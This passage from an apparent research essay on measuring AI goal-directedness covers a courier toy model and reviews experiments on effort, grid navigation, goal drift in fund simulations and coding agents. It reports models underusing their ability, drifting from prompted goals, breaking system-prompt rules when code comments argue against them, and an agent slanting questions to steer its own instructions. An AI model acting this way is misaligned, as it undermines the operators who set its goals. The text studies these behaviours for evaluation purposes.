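GD is only as accurate as that separate test. If the misreader gets 95 percent of its trips right but only 90 percent of the cards in the test, it scores 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Everitt and colleagues treat any score above 1 as a sign that someone has misjudged the agent's capabilities. A mistake is harder to notice when a courier is as careless in the reading test as on its trips, because it gets the same score of 1 as a courier with bad eyesight. Everitt and colleagues assume that a small test demands less goal-directedness than the whole task, and this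 assumption fails for a courier that never tries hard at anything.

### The objection that obedience is an ordinary goal

It may seem that a separate property is unnecessary, because the follower always wants the same thing, which is to carry out its instruction. The argument has four premises:

1. Each instruction g has a utility function U_g over outcomes.
2. These functions combine into one, U\*(g, x) = U_g(x), where x is the outcome, and U\* stays the same whatever the instruction.
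3. A system pursues the named goal under every instruction if and only if it pursues U\*.
4. Pursuing one unchanging utility function is ordinary goal-directedness.

If all four are true, conditional goal-directedness is ordinary goal-directedness with respect to U\*. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish, 2024) takes a similar view of chatbots. Frankish applies Dennett's intentional strategy to them as generously as he can and concludes that they perform only one type of intentional action, however varied their replies. He also cites Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should not attribute richer beliefs and desires than prediction requires. A single desire to do as asked looks more parsimonious than a new desire for every prompt.

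The first premise is true of the instructions in the class because the definition excludes those that name no goal. The second only changes how the problem is written down, like adding the goal to the state in reinforcement learning.

The third premise is true only if the system has no influence over which instruction it gets. U\* does more than rank the outcomes under each instruction. It also compares outcomes under different instructions, for example being on the left when told "left" with being on the right when told "right". The follower's obedience tells us nothing about that comparison. Choose any positive number a_g and any number b_g for each instruction, and define

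U′(g, x) = a_g U_g(x) + b_g

A system that maximises U′ obeys every instruction just as well as one that maximises U\*. But if b_left is much larger than b_right, the system maximising U′ gets more utility when told "left", and it will act to receive that instruction if it can. A conditional score of 1 is therefore compatible with infinitely many ordinary goals, including U\*.

A blank card causes a similar problem. Suppose the misreading courier's utility is 1 for carrying out an instruction and 0 for failing, so that a card with a word on it is worth 0.9 on average. If a blank card has utility 1, the courier is better off without instructions, and if it has utility 0, the courier has a reason to look for some. A utility function that covers blank cards must assign them a value. Conditional goal-directedness doesn't need one, because when nobody gives an instruction, the named goal is neither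 achieved nor failed.

Parsimony doesn't support the objection. "Pursue U_g when told g" is already a single short rule, and U\* adds preferences about which instructions to receive that aren't needed to predict the follower's trips. Frankish's example shows how much prediction depends on the map. If we dealt with a chatbot in a language we didn't know, we could predict that it would reply appropriately, but not what it would say. Similarly, we can't use "it wants to satisfy the instruction" to predict what the follower will do until someone specifies what would satisfy each instruction.

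A better argument for the objection is that something must make the follower read its card. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, argues that an agent that learns its values from people must start with some motivations, because a blank slate would have no motivation to do anything, including learning. But a thermostat responds to its dial without wanting to know the setting. A standing desire to obey becomes a useful explanation only when a system makes an effort to find out what its instructions are.

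The fourth premise is a matter of definition, and an objector may call the pursuit of U\* ordinary goal-directedness. But then the follower and the fixed mover both have an ordinary, unchanging goal, and we still need a way to say that only the fixed mover has a favourite side. No new mathematics is necessary, since existing measures can score the pursuit of U\* once the instruction is a target variable. But this score differs from the fixed-goal score, which can't distinguish the follower from the coin-tosser when the instructions are evenly mixed.

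### With no instruction, or some control over it

The differences that the conditional score leaves out show up in behaviour. Here are three versions of the follower, all of which score 1.

| Version | Given a card | Given a blank card | Allowed to ask for its own instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Obeys | Waits | Asks "Left or right?" |
| Left-leaning | Obeys | Goes left | Asks "Left, as usual?" |
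| Eager | Obeys | Looks for a customer | Asks for as many short trips as possible |

The left-leaning version has its own goal, which instructions can override. The eager version has a standing goal of carrying out as many instructions as it can. Only the idle version shows no sign of having a goal until someone tells it what to do.

The last column follows Armstrong's argument that an agent whose values depend on the answer to a question may avoid asking it, or ask it in a way it expects to change the answer. Suppose that carrying out an instruction is worth 1 to the courier on the left and 0.8 on the right, because the walk there is longer. A neutral question gets each answer half the time, for an average of 0.9. If a slanted question gets "left" 80 percent of the time, the average is 0.96. The courier gains 0.06 by slanting its question, and it still carries out every instruction it receives.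 Where it can swap the card, it can gain in the same way.

A related forum post, *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?*, calls a system goal agnostic if we can't describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world outside it, and if a random sample of its behaviour is very unlikely to be that of a dangerous optimiser. The post's main candidates are models trained only to predict text. Given an empty prompt, such a model produces an arbitrary string, whereas a powerful optimiser starts acting on the world as soon as someone turns it on.

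In the discussion below the *FAQ*, its author compares a system that performs Bayesian inference with one that wants to perform it. The second might try to keep acquiring resources to do more inference. The idle and eager couriers differ in the same way. A commenter asks how anyone could tell a goal-agnostic agent from one that only wants to look goal agnostic, since both would do whatever people asked. The author replies that an agent that behaved that way in all circumstances would be goal agnostic. This reply is consistent, but an evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only some circumstances.

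A system with no unconditional goal can still be unsafe. The *FAQ* describes a machine with a switch that activates either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, but once someone activates DevilBot, it probably won't let anyone switch it back. The *FAQ* argues that a language model is like a switch with so many positions that nobody would land on DevilBot by accident, but someone who wanted DevilBot would search for the right position.

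Researchers can also test what language models do when nobody assigns them a goal. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals in a task from cognitive science. People explored gradually, and their choices varied from person to person. Most of the models either kept exploiting a single solution or performed surprisingly badly. Behavior differed between models but was similar across copies of the same model. A request to choose a goal is still a prompt, so the experiment doesn't quite show how models behave without instructions, but it suggests that they have habits that a test of how well they pursue assigned goals would miss.

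### How precisely an instruction names a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal can be specified at many levels of detail, and this criticism applies to the map from instructions to utility functions. They ask whether a mouse that goes for the cheese wants that particular piece or any cheese, whether it would still come if it could only eat later, and whether legally owning the cheese would satisfy it. They see no good way, in general, to distinguish a system directed at a state described by n propositions from one directed at a state described by those n and one more. This is part of their case against treating any goal-directedness score as objective.

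Instructions can also leave the goal underspecified. A textbook chapter, *Agent Design Space*, distinguishes achievement goals, which have to be true in some final state, from maintenance goals, which have to be true in every state the agent visits. "Keep left" could mean ending up on the left or never leaving it. People also usually want more than their words specify. *Getting What You Want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) gives the example of Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no desire that drinking spoiled milk would satisfy.

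Suppose each side of the corridor has a front door and a back door, and customers want each of the four doors equally often. The card names only the side. A label on the parcel gives the door, and all the couriers can read it, but the follower, the fixed mover and the contrarian ignore it and always use the front door. An analyst could map each instruction to the correct side or to the correct door. A random choice among the four doors succeeds half the time under the side map and a quarter of the time under the door map.

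| Courier | GD when the side counts | GD when the door counts |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | 1 | 0.33 |
| Fixed mover | 0 | 0 |
| Contrarian | −1 | −0.33 |
| Right side, always the wrong door | 1 | −0.33 |

The follower's score falls by two thirds although its behaviour stays the same, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score on its own tells us little. Without the label, the follower would score 1 on both maps, because no courier could find the right door more than half the time. A more detailed map lowers a system's score only if the system could have acted on the extra details.

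The first three couriers rank in the same order on both maps, so we can say that the follower is more obedient than the fixed mover without deciding whether doors matter. We can't rank the last courier against the fixed mover this way, because it scores higher than the fixed mover on one map and lower on the other. An analyst who is unsure what customers mean can calculate the score on several plausible maps and report only the comparisons that hold on all of them.

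The conditional score also has an advantage over scores for goals that nobody has stated, because we can ask a customer which door she meant but can't ask a mouse whether it wanted a particular piece of cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a system's goal need not be wholly inside it, and describe a mouse that searches for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow. This helps conditional goal-directedness, since the named goal depends on what the customer meant and not on how the courier represents it. The courier might understand "left" only as "towards the window" and still be obedient.

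They also accept that such measures may be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use them only in suitable settings. They suggest that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in principle deal with some of the awkward examples they raise, such as a stone that supposedly wants cheese. A stone can do only one thing, so its best and random returns are equal, and the formula gives 0/0 instead of a number that might mislead. A conditional score meets their requirement if the analyst publishes the map with it. The score still can't establish that the system is pursuing exactly the named goal.

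### Both, either or neither

Pursuing a fixed goal sometimes competes with pursuing the goal named in the prompt. Let a be the probability that a courier steps left when told "left", and b the probability that it steps left when told "right". If the two instructions are equally likely, its conditional GD is a − b. The same formula, with a reward of 1 for ending on the left and −1 for ending on the right, gives a fixed-goal score of a + b − 1. The conditional and fixed-goal scores add up to 2a − 1, which is at most 1. If the fixed goal is to be on the right, they add up to 1 − 2b, which is also at most 1. So no courier in the corridor can score above one half on both conditional GD and a fixed goal.

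To score high on both, a system needs a fixed goal about something its instructions leave open. For example, a courier that goes wherever it is told and always turns off the lamp on its way scores 1 for the instruction and 1 for darkness. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) suggests how such a goal might arise. Some octopuses have learned that hunting with fish is beneficial, and may then look for fish whenever they hunt. Similarly, a courier might at first turn off the lamp because an instruction required it, and later do so on every trip.

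A system can also score high for a fixed goal but low for goals given in a prompt, or low for both. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine qualifies because it prefers winning to losing, but it scores high only for that fixed goal, since it keeps trying to win even if someone asks it to lose. On their account, a model trained only to predict human text has no such preference. It may also continue an instruction with similar text instead of obeying it, so it can score low for both kinds of goal. They add that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, can easily make the model goal-directed.

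The robot Eli, described in *Extensible Grounding of Speech for Robot Instruction* (2018), scores high only for goals that people name. It carries out spoken commands and discusses them when it is unsure, but the paper says it lacks motivation of its own. The paper proposes adding some, partly by making sudden noises intrinsically interesting to the robot. If that worked and Eli still obeyed commands, it would score high both for named goals and for goals of its own.

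Most deployed language models probably fall between these cases. Everitt and colleagues score only the goal in the prompt, and note that training may also have taught models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which can conflict with doing a task precisely. A conditional score below 1 doesn't show whether such a conflict is the cause, but the fixed-goal score can help. The lopsided courier always obeys "left" but obeys "right" only 80 percent of the time. It has the same conditional score as the careless courier, 0.8, but for the fixed goal of being on the left, the lopsided courier scores 0.2 and the careless one scores 0.

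## Measurements on language models given a goal in the prompt

Most experiments on language models estimate only the conditional score. They name a goal in the prompt and check how well the model pursues it, which can't show whether the model would have behaved much the same under a different instruction. A few experiments change the goal or add a conflicting one, and their results allow a rough estimate of both scores.

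### Building towers

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, using their measure of how much of its ability a model applies to a goal. The models played a text game with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. At each turn a model could reason in text and then give one command, such as measuring a block or stacking it on another. Each model did each task with 30 random seeds. There were four tasks:

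- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- Cognitive effort: given all the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible.
- Plan and execute: choose the two towers and also build them, while the game randomly changes about a fifth of the model's actions and adds irrelevant Wikipedia text to about a fifth of its own replies.
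- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The first task shows how the researchers worked out what a model was capable of. Measurements are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. The prompt explains that repeated measurements help, and the model may take as many as it likes. In a separate test, the model's only job is to find the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times:

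1. Take the block heights from a real run, together with the height of the tower that the model built.
2. Add an error from the separate test to each block's height. This gives the estimates that the model should have been able to make.
3. Choose the two blocks with the highest estimates and add up their true heights. This is the tower the model would have built if it had measured as carefully as in the separate test.
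4. Choose two blocks at random and add up their heights, for comparison.

The formula uses the averages of the three tower heights. A commenter on the forum post *GDM paper* asks how this can work when the task has only one subtask. The simulation uses the same test for every block and assumes no mistakes in the rest of the task. A model that measured well but stacked the wrong block by accident would therefore score lower on goal-directedness.

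In an invented example, the blocks are 10, 8 and 7 cm tall, and the model already knows that the first belongs in the tower. If it measures each of the other two once, it will put them in the wrong order 17 percent of the time. Measuring each four times reduces this to 3 percent. If the model takes four measurements of each in the separate test, it could build towers averaging 17.97 cm. If it takes only one of each in the tower task, its towers average 17.83 cm, while random pairs average 16.67 cm. Its score is (17.83 − 16.67)/(17.97 − 16.67), or 0.89, although it took a quarter of the measurements it could have taken.

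### How much of their ability the models used

Most of the models fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

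Fewer measurements don't always mean less effort, though. In an information-gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, then measured only the two tallest three more times each. It averaged 2.5 measurements per block and built the best possible tower. Most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed, which is better evidence of low effort.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so the length of the conversation doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

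The score also distinguished effort from success. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers about as well in it as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect in the building test but no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model, but every task involved stacking blocks.

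The researchers also tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation in the information-gathering task. It built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than its measuring ability allowed. The effect of the discouraging prompt is harder to interpret, because a model that stops trying when told not to bother is arguably following instructions.

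The method assumes that a model can work out how the subtasks fit together. Judging from the logs, the models nearly always could, but they needed a hint that their first arrangement of the blocks might not be the best. A full score on one task doesn't establish that a model is fully goal-directed, since several models used all their ability on the cognitive-effort task but not on others.

Because Everitt and colleagues score models only on the goal in the prompt, their test can miss a model's other preferences. They never asked models to build the shortest tower, so a model that preferred tall towers would have done well at information gathering.

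*GDM paper* objects that the test is already mostly saturated. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 percent and GPT-4 above 70 percent, which leaves little room to detect whether later models are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues instead emphasise that the models still fall short. Both readings fit the scores, and the example with three blocks suggests that a model can score near the top and still be quite careless. All eight models are now old, so their scores are best read as a record of early 2025.

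### Finding the way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examines one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. The model receives a text map of a grid showing the walls, its own position and a goal square, and has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers made 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with layouts ranging from no obstacles to a full maze. They ran the model ten times on each grid and compared its moves with those of an optimal policy.

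On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of the model's moves were optimal, compared with 78.7 percent on the largest. Unlike the tower study, this comparison doesn't adjust for the model's ability, so the decline might just mean that larger grids are harder.

The researchers then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start with the goal. These changes had no statistically significant effect on the model's success or accuracy. A system that always went to the top right corner would have failed this test. However, the changes moved only the goal square and left the instruction to reach it the same, so the test didn't measure how the model responds when the prompt gives it a different goal.

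Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In the grids with two equally short routes, it reached the goal 71.4 percent of the time when one route had a key and 75.5 percent when neither did.

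The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, as in many games. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained what keys do and said the model must pick one up before opening a door. An experimenter could test whether the attraction comes from training by leaving this explanation out.

### What the probes add

Behaviour alone can't always show whether a model misread its prompt or read it correctly and acted carelessly. The grid study tries to distinguish the two by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some fact from these activations. One probe predicted whether each square held the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. Before the model began to reason, the probe identified about 70 percent of squares correctly. Even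 on the largest grids, its best guess for the goal's location was on average less than two steps from the correct square.

The researchers treated the decoded map as the model's beliefs and checked whether its moves were optimal on that map. In the table of results, wall density runs from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze).

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
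|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 94.6% | No wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves were correct according to the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many of its failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

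The idea is useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentage suggests. On average, the real grid predicts 86.9 percent of the model's moves, while the decoded map predicts 82.5 percent. Some wrong moves would also match an inaccurate map by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid. Of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, 61 to 87 percent were right on the real grid, depending on grid size, so many of the disagreements are probably the probe's mistakes rather than the model's.

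Accuracy rises if the probe is allowed to output several candidate positions for the model and the goal. The researchers take this as a sign that the model is uncertain about these positions, but extra candidates also make any move more likely to count as optimal.

Another probe was used to look for plans in the model's activations by predicting its upcoming moves. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time from activations after reasoning, compared with 41.5 percent from activations before reasoning and 25 percent for guessing. For sequences of five moves or more, the activations from before reasoning were more informative, although the probe got all five moves right in only 7.3 percent of cases. Reasoning seems to make the activations more informative about the next move but less informative about longer sequences.

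A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. To test whether this one did, the researchers replaced some of its activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but replacing them in all layers at once always did. The information that determines its moves therefore seems to be spread across layers.

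Even a perfect probe of this kind would not show whether a model was trying to reach the goal square or avoid it, because the model would need the same map either way. The map can help explain why a model fails, but researchers have to infer what the model is trying to do from its moves or from some other probe.

### A prompted goal under pressure

Estimating a fixed-goal score as well requires giving the same model two conflicting goals in turn. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, did this with a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, to tell the model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. Each stock was good for one goal and bad for the other. The model then received news articles and stakeholder emails arguing for the opposing goal, but never a direct order to change course.

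The researchers measured goal drift, which is how far the share of the budget invested in the right stocks fell below its level in a run without pressure. Let d_P be the drift when the prompt names profit, and d_E the drift when it names low emissions. Suppose that without pressure the model invests everything as instructed, and that all the drifting money goes into the other group of stocks. The courier's formulas then give

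conditional score = 1 − d_P − d_E

fixed score for low emissions = d_P − d_E

The table applies the formulas to the ranges that Arike and colleagues report for a simple statement of the goal. They don't calculate these scores themselves. The results are rough because some of the drift was money left uninvested.

| Models | Drift from profit | Drift from low emissions | Conditional score | Fixed score for low emissions |
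|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.25 to 0.37 | 0.03 to 0.24 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.25 to 0.37 | −0.30 to −0.15 | 0.53 to 0.68 |

The second pair of models invested more in profitable stocks when told to minimise emissions than when told to maximise profits, because the emails always opposed the goal in the prompt and the models mostly followed the emails.

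Drift fell to a low level under a stronger prompt, which added that the model had one and only one goal and should completely ignore the other. The conditional score was then close to 1 and the fixed score close to 0 for the same models. One explanation is that the simple prompt left room for interpretation. A model that took the stakeholders' emails as information about what the fund wanted could drift under the simple prompt but not under the stronger one.

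The apparent preference for low emissions is also uncertain. A language model wrote the emails for both directions, and Arike and colleagues can't tell whether the difference in drift comes from the tested models' preferences or from differences between the texts.

### A goal left over from earlier

A model's earlier behavior may also affect how well it follows an instruction. In another experiment, Arike and colleagues told models to pursue profit first, as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even when the first phase had lasted 64 trading quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Models were more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy the wrong ones.

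To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the first phase with one token repeated to the same length, and drift was much lower for most models. When they filled the first phase with meaningless replies attributed to the model, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that models imitate their own earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

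Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiments with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Emails and news no longer had much effect on any of the models. The researchers added two more direct tests. In one, they changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. In the other, the system prompt set profit as the goal and the user immediately asked for low emissions. The table shows which goal four of the models usually pursued.

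| Model | Prompt names profit, emails urge low emissions | Prompt changes from profit to low emissions | Prompt names profit, user asks for low emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Profit | Low emissions | Profit |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Profit | Low emissions | Low emissions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard version | Profit | Profit | Low emissions |
| Qwen3-235B | Profit | Profit | Profit |

In the first two columns of results, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have a conditional score near 1 and a fixed score near 0. The behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B looks more like a tendency to continue with an earlier goal than a preference for profit, although those two columns alone make them look like fixed movers that always pursue profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 readily gave up profit when a user asked it to. When an experiment began with low emissions as the goal and then required a switch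 to profit, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B kept too much money in low-emission stocks.

An experimenter who tests only one order of goals can easily mistake this tendency for a fixed goal. The tendency can also vary within a model family, since the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually did switch from profit to low emissions.

A model can also drift from its goal when the earlier behaviour in its context is another model's. In their fund experiments, Menon and colleagues had models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted away from profit for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, although neither had drifted when it started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to profit. In a similar experiment with a hospital queue, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. A conditional score can therefore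 depend on the kind of task and the rest of the model's context, as well as on the instruction. The samples were small, with ten runs per fund experiment and five per hospital experiment.

### Rules that conflict with trained values

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues tested instructions against values that models probably acquired in training (*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, 2026). Three coding agents each worked through 12 programming tasks per run under a rule in the system prompt. For example, one rule required them to anonymise user records, and the opposite rule required them to leave the records unchanged. The researchers tested each rule with and without arguments against it in the code comments, and ran every version ten times.

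These rules limit how an agent may carry out its task. An agent could complete every task and still break its rule each time, so following such rules is different from pursuing a named goal.

We can use the same two formulas here, with rates of rule-breaking in place of drift. In the codebase without the comments, GPT-5 mini followed both rules about user records almost perfectly. It behaved like a follower, with a conditional score near 1 and a fixed score near 0. In the codebase with the comments, it broke the rule against anonymising nearly every time but almost never broke the rule requiring it. It behaved like a fixed mover, with a conditional score of nearly 0 and a fixed score for privacy of nearly 1.

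Saebo and colleagues interpret this asymmetry as a sign that some models value privacy and security more than usefulness or convenience. Alternatively, the comments favouring privacy may have been more persuasive. Some announced a mandatory legal policy and warned of large fines, while one comment on the other side said that removing demographic data had reduced accuracy. An agent could also reasonably treat a notice from the legal department as information about what its employer now wanted.

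The wording can't be the whole explanation, because another agent, Grok Code Fast 1, responded to the same sets of comments in the opposite way and was more likely to break the rule that protected privacy. The models must therefore differ in their values, in how they weigh such comments against the system prompt, or both.

GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke a rule telling them to write passwords directly into the code, even when no comments argued against the rule. A language model that checked the transcripts for deliberate violations did not find that these were deliberate, so the agents may just have failed to follow the rule. Counting such failures as evidence of a preference for security would make the fixed score too high.
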